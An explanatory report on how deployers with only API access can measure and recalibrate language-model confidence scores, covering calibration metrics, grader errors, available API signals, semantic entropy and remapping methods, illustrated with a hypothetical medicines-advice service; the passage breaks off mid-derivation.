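# Can deployers recalibrate a language model without access to its weights?

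## What does it mean to recalibrate a model one can only query?

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Most organisations that build products on such models do not train them. They send prompts to a provider's programming interface (API) and get text back, while the provider keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A person or organisation in this position is a deployer. Many deployers want a confidence score with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. They want these scores to be calibrated, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Recalibration means adjusting the scores after training, using examples whose correct answers the deployer knows.

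Suppose a service answers the public's questions about medicines by forwarding them to a hosted model. A caller asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium, and the model returns a fluent reply. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which a physician gets a confident, wrong reply about a drug interaction and nothing in the API response flags the error. The service can show the reply, have a pharmacist check it, or withhold it and refer the caller elsewhere. Suppose that a check counts as a loss of 1, a wrong answer that reaches a caller counts as a loss of 6, and the pharmacist catches every error. If a reply is right with probability p, showing it has an expected loss of 6(1 − p), so the service should show it without a check when p exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. At night, when no pharmacist is on duty, the loss from withholding an answer replaces the loss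 from a check in this calculation.

The rule is only as reliable as p, and providers rarely publish anything that would help estimate it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The service therefore has to measure calibration itself, using a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right.

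### Measuring a confidence score

Formally, a score C is calibrated if P(right | C = q) = q for every value q. No finite sample can confirm this at every q, so people use summary measures. The table shows ten invented replies from the medicines service, eight of which are right. The "stated" column gives verbalized confidence, the level the model writes when the prompt asks for one. The other two columns give scores the service could use instead.

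| Reply | Verdict | Stated | Constant | Remapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | right | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | right | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | right | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 7 | right | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 8 | right | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
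| **ECE** | | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.1525 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With ten bins of equal width, the stated scores fall into two. The upper bin has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1.0, a gap of 0.05, and the lower bin has a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.25. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. With five bins, all the answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.8, so ECE drops to 0.10 even though the model and its answers are the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this dependence on binning and add that papers rarely justify their choice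 of bins.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. For the stated scores, replies 1 to 5 contribute 0.0025 each, replies 6 to 8 0.0225 each, and the two wrong replies 0.7225 each. The total is 1.525, so the mean over the ten replies is 0.1525.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. The ten replies form 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs. The right answer has the higher stated score in ten pairs and ties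 in the other six, so the AUROC is (10 + 3)/16, or 0.81.

The constant score assigns 0.8 to everything. Since 80% of the replies are right, its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero. It also has an AUROC of 0.5, the value for a coin flip, and it gives the service no way to pick out the two bad replies. Under the cost rule above, the constant sends all ten replies to the pharmacist, at a cost of ten checks. The stated scores all exceed 0.83, so the service shows everything, lets two errors through and pays the equivalent of twelve checks. The remapped scores, which replace each stated level with the accuracy observed at that level, lead it to show five replies and check five. (A real deployer would fit the map on a calibration set of labelled examples and test it on others. Five right answers out of five are thin evidence for a confidence of 1.0.)

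Remapping did not change AUROC because it kept the answers in the same order. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The stated scores have a Brier score of 0.1525, of which 0.0325 comes from miscalibration and is removed by the map. The remaining 0.12 comes from right and wrong answers that share a confidence level, and relabelling that level cannot separate them.

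Real measurements show much the same pattern. Hayes and colleagues collected verbalized confidence on 1,953 test responses and recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled answers. ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034, while AUROC stayed at 0.610. The Brier score improved from 0.326 to 0.232, but a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any data. A score based only on response length reached an ECE of 0.028, so a deployer who looked at ECE alone would have had reason to prefer it to the recalibrated confidence, even though its AUROC was lower, at 0.566.

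Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment than confidence scores that match how often the model is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, which measures ranking, because models often report confidence on the wrong scale. A deployer with labelled examples can usually fix the scale, so it has good reason to compare raw signals by AUROC first. It also needs calibration once it sets a threshold from costs, as the medicines service does.

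### When is a free-text answer right?

All of these measures assume that the verdict column is already filled in. That is reasonable for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, because a grader only has to compare two labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels" and "avoid the combination unless a doctor is monitoring your blood" may both be acceptable replies to the caller. A third reply might name the interaction correctly but give the wrong advice, and someone has to decide whether to count it as right, wrong or something in between.

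Automatic graders make these decisions at scale, and their mistakes pass into the recalibration. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested exact match, a grader that accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference, on 141 short factual answers. It rejected 48 of the 115 answers that human annotators judged correct, mostly because they were paraphrases or the reference lists were faulty or incomplete, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Feng and colleagues then used exact-match labels to choose among several confidence rules, including raw verbalized confidence and recalibrated versions of it. The chosen rules beat raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored with exact-match labels, but were 0.103 points worse than raw confidence when the same answers were scored with human labels. At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, they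 accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones.

The reversal follows from the algebra of the Brier score. When rules a and b compete, a grader shifts the difference between their scores, a minus b, by

−2 Σ wᵢ (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ)

where the p's are the two rules' confidences in answer i, s is the grader's mark, Y is the human verdict and w is the answer's weight. A grading error has no effect where the rules agree. Where they differ, rejecting a correct answer favours whichever rule trusted that answer less. In the table above, suppose exact match had rejected replies 1 and 2 over their phrasing. Observed accuracy in the upper group would fall to 0.6, the same as in the lower group, and the map would turn into a constant that sends every reply to the pharmacist. The evidence for the reversal itself is still modest. On a fresh set of questions Feng and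 colleagues found a loss of only 0.017 under human labels, with an interval that includes zero.

Deployers can also use a second language model as the grader. This can work very well for factual questions with a clear answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model's verdicts matched a human annotator's in 98 to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question. Model graders have trouble when the reference is incomplete. Feng and colleagues tested them on 26 answers that annotators found factually correct but the dataset's reference-based labels marked as incorrect. Graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1.

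Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) stress in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that verdicts can also change with the judge's prompt, the choice of judge model, or a second run. They show that if a judge flips each verdict at random with probability e, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2e) + e. With 10% random errors, the 0.81 in the table would appear as 0.75. Random errors hurt every method alike, but systematic ones can change which method looks best. A deployer can use a set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often its judge errs in each direction and then correct the measured accuracy, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the medicines service, a pharmacist therefore has to grade at least a sample by hand. The service's confidence scores will predict the verdicts of whatever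 grader it uses, so they will predict the truth only as far as those verdicts are correct.

### What an outside layer can change

Suppose the reply about lithium arrives with a stated confidence of 0.85. The service can change the number and report 0.6, as in the remapped column. It can also present a set of candidate answers, delete a doubtful sentence about dosage and keep the rest, or decline to answer. The service can use conformal prediction for all of these except changing the number. This method uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets a target success rate on average.

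None of these methods changes what the model knows. If it has learned something false about lithium, it will repeat the falsehood after recalibration, but with a lower confidence score. A set of candidate answers helps only if the model includes the right one. Declining to answer some questions makes the remaining answers more accurate but can discard correct replies. If the service shows only replies 1 to 5, everything it shows is right, but its answer rate, the share of questions it answers, falls to 50% and three correct replies go unused.

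An outside layer can still add new evidence about whether an answer is right. *Pinocchio*, the system that Hayes and colleagues' paper is named after, is a separate model trained on graded responses from seven language models. It takes a question and a response and estimates the probability that the response is correct, without changing the response. On the same 1,953 responses, its AUROC was 0.863, against 0.610 for verbalized confidence, though its ECE of 0.107 was worse than that of the Platt-scaled scores. Some services also route doubtful questions to a stronger model, one of the uses of confidence listed in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). This can produce a better answer, but the stronger model's confidence needs its own calibration.

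### Levels of access

What a deployer can do depends on what the provider exposes. A deployer who sees only text can ask the model how confident it is, or send the same question several times and see how much the answers agree. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which a deployer can use to compute a score for a single response. A fine-tuning API lets a customer train a version of the model on their own examples and use it, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A deployer with the full weights can read the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and retrain it towards any objective.

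OpenAI is restricting self-serve fine-tuning and lists January 6, 2027 as the cut-off date for creating jobs. According to the company's notice, quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model.

Black-box access means being able to send prompts and read outputs without seeing weights or internal activations. This definition includes log-probabilities wherever an API returns them, but authors draw the line in different places. Kang and colleagues reserve "black-box" for access to text alone and call access to token probabilities gray-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts both log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data in the gray category. *Fine-grained Approaches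 for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods as white-box, although most of their scores need only token probabilities. These labels therefore don't reliably show whether a method will work with a given API, since a "black-box" method may need a signal the API withholds and a "white-box" method may need only log-probabilities.

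The medicines service has black-box access to the model and a budget for perhaps a few hundred graded answers. How reliably can it decide whether to show, check or withhold an answer? What assumptions does that reliability depend on, and how long will it last once callers' questions change or the provider updates the model? How much better would the service do if someone with access to the weights had trained the model to be calibrated?

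## Which signs of confidence can a deployer get through an API?

A deployer can only recalibrate scores it can obtain, and the provider decides which ones are available. Four features of an API matter most: log-probabilities, control over temperature, the number of samples per request, and access to the model's reasoning. Temperature sets how random token choice is. Near 0, the model almost always writes its most probable token, and at 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Reasoning models, which include most current flagships, write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

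### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Samples per request | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | 0 to 2 | up to 128 | none |
| GPT-5 | no | fixed at 1 | varies | summaries |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | yes, with reasoning off | adjustable with reasoning off | varies | summaries |
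| GPT-5.5 and later | test each model | rejected by GPT-5.5 at its default setting | varies | summaries |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | no | fixed at 1 | 1 | summaries |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | option exists on Google Cloud; test each model | ignored | 1 | summaries |

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes an option to return the log-probability of every output token. It also lets deployers request up to 128 samples, all of them billed. OpenAI notes that support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and an older edition of its guide listed log-probabilities and temperature as unsupported on reasoning models. GPT-5 still supports neither, and its API returns an error if a request includes them.

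OpenAI's newer models return log-probabilities only under certain conditions. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and all four returned the log-probability of the token the model had written. Asking for two or more alternative tokens as well caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. A later reply, from March 2026 at the earliest, reported 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but the same error from GPT-5.4 mini. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, these options work only with reasoning effort set to "none". Defaults also differ between models. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reported that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request omits the reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 does not. For GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, a deployer should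 send a test request to the exact model before relying on log-probabilities. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the older models that return them without conditions, on January 14, 2027.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. According to the *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and allows exactly one sample per request. On Claude 4.7 and later, it returns an error for any temperature below 1 and treats any temperature above 1 as 1. The parameters listed on the *Class* page for Anthropic's own Ruby library also include no option for log-probabilities or multiple samples.

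Google deprecated temperature and two related sampling controls on July 21, 2026. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model ignores custom values for them. A deployer may not notice, because a request with temperature 0 still succeeds but returns ordinary random samples. The newest general-purpose Gemini models also no longer let deployers request several candidates at once, according to code comments in Google's guide to model settings, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*.

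According to rodrigomalara in *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*, log-probabilities from Gemini have been generally available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, since June 9, 2025. Google's request format still has fields for them, but this is weak evidence that any particular model supports them, because the format also has fields for temperature and candidate count, which the newest models don't support. A developer who moved to Google's newer Interactions API reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that the log-probability fields were gone.

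None of the three companies shows the full reasoning of its current models. Microsoft says the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's models are hidden. It offers summaries but doesn't guarantee one for every request, and it warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning may violate its usage policy. Claude Opus 5 returns an empty reasoning field unless the developer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes encrypted "thought signatures", which a developer can pass back to the model but cannot read. A summary may omit informative hesitations and abandoned attempts. Azure reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, and a deployer could test whether that count is a rough sign of difficulty.

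### Token probabilities

Where log-probabilities are available, they come with the answer and need no further call. A model assigns each token a probability given everything before it, so the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the probability that the model writes exactly these words, but the deployer wants to know the probability that what they say is true, which can be very different. Suppose the model in the medicines service would answer the lithium question with "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels" 35% of the time, "Yes, ibuprofen raises lithium levels" 30% of the time, "The combination can cause lithium toxicity" 15% of the time, and "They are safe together" 20% of the time. It gives a correct answer 80% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 35%. Holtzman,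 West and colleagues (2021) described this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, where different ways of writing the same answer compete for probability.

Length causes a second problem. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.36. The usual fix is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which brings this answer's score back to 0.95 but can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If another answer has 19 tokens with probability 0.99 and a twentieth, the choice between "safe" and "unsafe", with probability 0.5, its averaged score is 0.957, slightly higher than the first answer's.

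A deployer can avoid both problems by asking a second question with a one-word answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of the token for "true", which they called P(True). This method takes one short extra call. It also works fairly well where the API returns only the log-probability of the written token, because that limits the probability of the other answer. If the model writes "false" with probability 0.7, for example, "true" can have a probability of at most 0.3.

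Log-probabilities are harder to use as a sign of confidence with reasoning models. If a model's reasoning ends in "so the combination is unsafe", the model will give the word "unsafe" in its final answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The log-probability then mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, so a deployer whose service answers with reasoning on would be scoring those answers using the same model with reasoning off.

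### Asking the model for a number

Verbalized confidence works with any API, at the price of a few more tokens per answer.

A model's stated confidence is generated text like the rest of its reply, and models tend to produce the same few values. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Many answers therefore have the same stated confidence, and recalibration cannot separate them. This is consistent with the low AUROC that Hayes and colleagues measured for stated confidence.

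With the temperature fixed at 1, a model may also state 85% confidence on one call and 95% on the next for the same answer. Averaging over several calls reduces this variation and produces values between the round numbers. Since the deployer is then already paying for repeated samples, they can compare the answers as well.

### Asking the question again

A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer each time it is asked a question than when its answers vary. The simplest score is the share of sampled answers that agree with the one the deployer plans to show. A program can count matches for short answers with a fixed form, such as a dose in milligrams, but for free text a person or another model has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

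Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's replies vary in meaning. The deployer samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two replies in one group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Either a general language model or a small entailment model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, can make these comparisons.

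Suppose the medicines service samples ten replies about ibuprofen and lithium. Six warn in various words that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, three call the combination safe, and one claims that ibuprofen lowers lithium levels. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

H would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded replies would score 2.30 even if they all gave the same warning.

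This version counts samples and needs no log-probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also define a version that weights the samples by their token probabilities. The weighted version had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of open models and question sets, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The counting version also scored higher than these alternatives on sentence-length answers. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, none of them a reasoning model, so the ranking of the methods may carry over to current APIs better than the exact figures do.

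Entropy gives one score for all the samples from a question, but the service needs a score for the reply it shows. In the example, H is 0.90 whether the service shows the warning that six samples support or the claim that only one does. The share of agreeing samples is 0.6 for the warning and 0.1 for the claim. However, this share ignores how the other samples are spread. A 6–4 split and a 6–1–1–1–1 split both give the leading answer 0.6, while their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. With little extra computation, a deployer can calculate both scores from the same samples and compare their AUROC on graded answers.

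Estimating confidence from the agreement among ten samples costs ten times as much as asking once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including reasoning, costs 2.8 cents, and ten cost 28 cents. For 10,000 questions a month, that is $2,800 instead of $280. Adding a ten-token statement of confidence to each reply would add only $4 a month. Claude returns one sample per request, so ten samples require ten requests, though a service can send them in parallel to limit the delay. Ten samples also give only a coarse estimate. If eight of the ten replies match, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 0.44 to 0.97.

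More samples reduce that noise, but they do nothing about a mistake the model makes every time. If all ten replies call ibuprofen safe with lithium, agreement is 1.0, entropy is 0, and the service has the best possible score for a dangerous answer. This puts a ceiling on AUROC. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. In the bet between one right and one wrong answer, a right answer can at best tie with one of these errors, so

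AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

for any score based on agreement alone. If half of all errors are of this kind, the ceiling is 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues are explicit that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and not errors a model has learned systematically. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that the inconsistent kind becomes much rarer as models grow, while the frequency of repeated errors stays stable or even rises. If that trend has continued, s is larger for today's flagship models, and resampling is worth less on them than the older AUROC figures suggest.

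### Evidence from outside the model

To catch a repeated mistake, a deployer needs information that the model's own samples don't contain. One option is to have a second language model check the reply, which costs one more call. This helps to the extent that the two models fail on different questions. Tan and colleagues observed that repeated errors often differ between models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had built them. A second flagship model is therefore a useful check but far from an independent one, so agreement between the two should not count as two separate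 confirmations.

An entailment checker judges whether a trusted document, such as the official leaflet for lithium, supports the reply. Because that is its only task, the checker can be small and inexpensive. It depends on the service finding the right passage, and it helps little when the leaflet doesn't cover the topic. For a medicines service, where good reference texts exist, it is probably the most valuable addition to the model's own signals.

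A deployer can also train a classifier on past questions and answers that have been graded right or wrong. The Pinocchio system of Hayes and colleagues, which works this way, separated right from wrong answers far better than verbalized confidence did. Such a classifier runs once per reply and needs no extra calls to the provider, but it does need graded examples. The few hundred that the medicines service can afford are not many for training a text classifier from scratch. A classifier may also learn which topics the model handles badly, which is useful only while callers keep asking about the same topics.

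The last option is to run or rent an open-weight model as a surrogate, give it the same question, and use its token probabilities in place of those the provider withholds. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tested this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, when GPT-4's API returned no probabilities. On 9 of 12 question sets, the surrogate's probabilities predicted GPT-4's errors better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did. Across all 12, stated confidence scored 80.5%, a combination of the two signals scored 84.6%, and a random baseline scored about 7 points below stated confidence. These scores measure accuracy as the system answers more questions, so they are not comparable with AUROC. The method works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so correlated errors are a problem here too. It is also unreliable on questions that only the stronger model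 can answer.

### What is lost when log-probabilities are missing?

In direct comparisons, methods that do without token probabilities lose surprisingly little accuracy. Xiong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.522 for these methods and 0.605 for those that used token probabilities, and called the gap narrow. Neither figure is good enough to build a service on. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of chat-trained models was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. The counting version of semantic entropy also did better than P(True), which requires log-probabilities.

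Without log-probabilities, the deployer loses a score that comes with the answer at no extra charge and rarely produces ties. To get a comparably fine-grained score from a Claude model, the medicines service has to pay for repeated calls, run a second model or train a classifier. It can limit the expense by asking for a stated confidence with every reply and drawing further samples only when that number falls in a middle range. This saves money only if the stated numbers vary enough to pick out a middle range. It also doesn't catch a mistake that the model repeats confidently, so the entailment check against the leaflet should run on every reply. The service would have to follow the same procedure on its graded examples, because a score from one sample and a score from ten are different measurements even when both are 0.8.

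## How much does remapping a confidence score repair?

Once the medicines service has chosen how to score replies, it can grade a few hundred past replies and fit a map from the score to the observed accuracy. The map then corrects the score of each new reply without further calls to the model. Four common methods for fitting the map are Platt scaling, temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression. All four can work from a single number per answer, so a deployer who sees only text can use them.

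### How the four maps work

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Let logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) be its inverse. The corrected confidence is

ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

Logistic regression chooses the a and b that make the observed verdicts most probable. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −1, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a stated 0.85 becomes 0.47. A stated confidence of 1 has an infinite logit, so the deployer has to lower it slightly first. Hayes and colleagues avoid this adjustment by fitting the curve to c itself.

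Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the intercept b. Its one parameter, T, gives ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T). A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, but no T can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so the method corrects poorly when a model is usually wrong and usually confident. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.568 for the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the same model started at 0.176, and temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026).

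In its original form, temperature scaling divides the logits of all the answer options by T before converting them to probabilities. Logits are the raw scores a model computes for each possible token. A deployer can use the log-probabilities of all the options instead, since they differ from the logits by a constant that cancels out in the conversion. If there are more than two options, an API that returns only the chosen option's log-probability doesn't provide enough information to do this.

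Histogram binning sorts the graded replies into bins by score and replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin. The "remapped" column in the table of ten replies came from this method with two bins.

Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but the data determine where the steps fall. It finds the non-decreasing function f that minimizes Σ (f(cᵢ) − Yᵢ)², where Yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm starts with the accuracy at each score and merges neighbours wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose replies with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 are right in 5 of 10, 7 of 10, 12 of 20 and 18 of 20 cases. Accuracy drops from 0.7 at a score of 0.8 to 0.6 at a score of 0.9, so the algorithm merges these two scores and gives both their combined accuracy of 19/30, or 0.63. The corrected scores are 0.5, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.9.

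### How many labels does each map need?

More flexible maps need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) grouped a model's decisions by type and counted how many labels per group each map needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original value.

| Map | Numbers to fit | Labels per bucket | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 10 | cannot move a score across 0.5 |
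| Platt | 2 | 20 | misses patterns that are not S-shaped |
| Histogram | one per bin | 40 | overfits bins with few labels |
| Isotonic | one per step | 80 | overfits small sets, especially at the ends of the scale |

Temperature scaling was almost as good with 10 labels per bucket (an ECE of 0.089) as with 320 (0.078). Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 at 320.

The overfitting is easy to quantify for histogram binning. If a bin holds n graded replies and its true accuracy is p, the bin's estimated accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8, that is 0.07 with 30 replies and 0.13 with 10. Isotonic regression is most likely to overfit at the top of the scale, where a short run of right answers produces a corrected confidence of 1. Hayes and colleagues used isotonic maps that typically had 10 to 30 steps and limited their output to between 0.01 and 0.99.

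Studies disagree about which map is best. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on mathematical questions, and isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most. Fifty labels already helped substantially, although two of the datasets needed more for a stable improvement. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared all four maps in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* and found Platt scaling consistently best. Lin and colleagues rule out binning and isotonic regression for typical software engineering benchmarks because the datasets are too small. For the medicines service, with perhaps 300 graded replies, Platt scaling is the safer default.

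Remapping can worsen scores that are already well calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of three models on seven datasets. ECE fell in 19 of the 21 cases, including one drop from 0.549 to 0.021, but in another case it rose from 0.005 to 0.026.

The size of the improvement also depends on how one measures it. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, recalibrated models that answer questions about medical images. On open-ended questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. With bins that each held the same number of answers, the error fell from 0.418 to only 0.100. Byun and colleagues prefer these bins because overconfident models put most of their scores near 1, which leaves the other bins almost empty when bins have equal width.

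### What a calibrated score is worth to a user

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measured whether recalibrated confidence helps people decide when to use an answer. Its Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) assumes that a user with risk threshold t gains 1 from a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) from a wrong one and gets 0 if the system abstains. On average, answering then scores at least as well as abstaining when the probability of being right is at least t. The medicines service fits this scheme, with t equal to its threshold of 5/6.

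A system with confidence s answers the users whose threshold is at most s. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, its score for one question is

U = s if the answer is right, and U = s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

BAS is the mean of U over all questions. A wrong answer scores −2.05 at a confidence of 0.95 and −3.62 at 0.99. Always abstaining is the same as setting s to 0 on every question, which scores 0.

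Wu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and tested it on another 1,000. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that the models in the study mostly got wrong.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | −0.000 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 |
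| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 |

The repair looks almost complete when measured by ECE. Under BAS, a user who followed the raw confidence would have done far worse than one who never used the model, and recalibration would have brought the two about level.

Isotonic regression had mostly learned each model's average accuracy on SimpleQA. Llama-3.3-70B answered 19.4% of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 0.194 would score 0.194 + 0.806 × ln 0.806, or 0.020, and perfect knowledge of which answers were right would score 0.194. The recalibrated model scored 0.024. For each of the other four models, a constant confidence equal to its accuracy also scores within 0.01 of the recalibrated model. Estimating an average takes few labels, which helps explain why recalibration needed so few. With 50 labels, the ECE of GPT-oss-120B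 was already down to 6.3%, but with 10 it was still 23.9%.

BAS also depends heavily on accuracy. Without recalibration, GPT-4o had a BAS of 0.70 on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. It got 91.3% of the questions right, and assigning every answer a confidence of 0.913 would have given the same BAS.

### What no map of the score can remove

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ARE YOU SURE YOUR LLM IS SURE?*, introduce a framework called RADAR for repairing confidence scores, deciding whether to adopt a repair, and looking for the errors that remain. It starts from a decomposition of squared risk, the expected Brier score. Let P be the original score and Z all the information available about the question and the reply, including P. Write m(Z) = E[Y | Z] for the probability that the reply is right given all of this, and q(P) = E[Y | P] for the accuracy among replies with the same score.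 If the deployer reports τ(P), the error is

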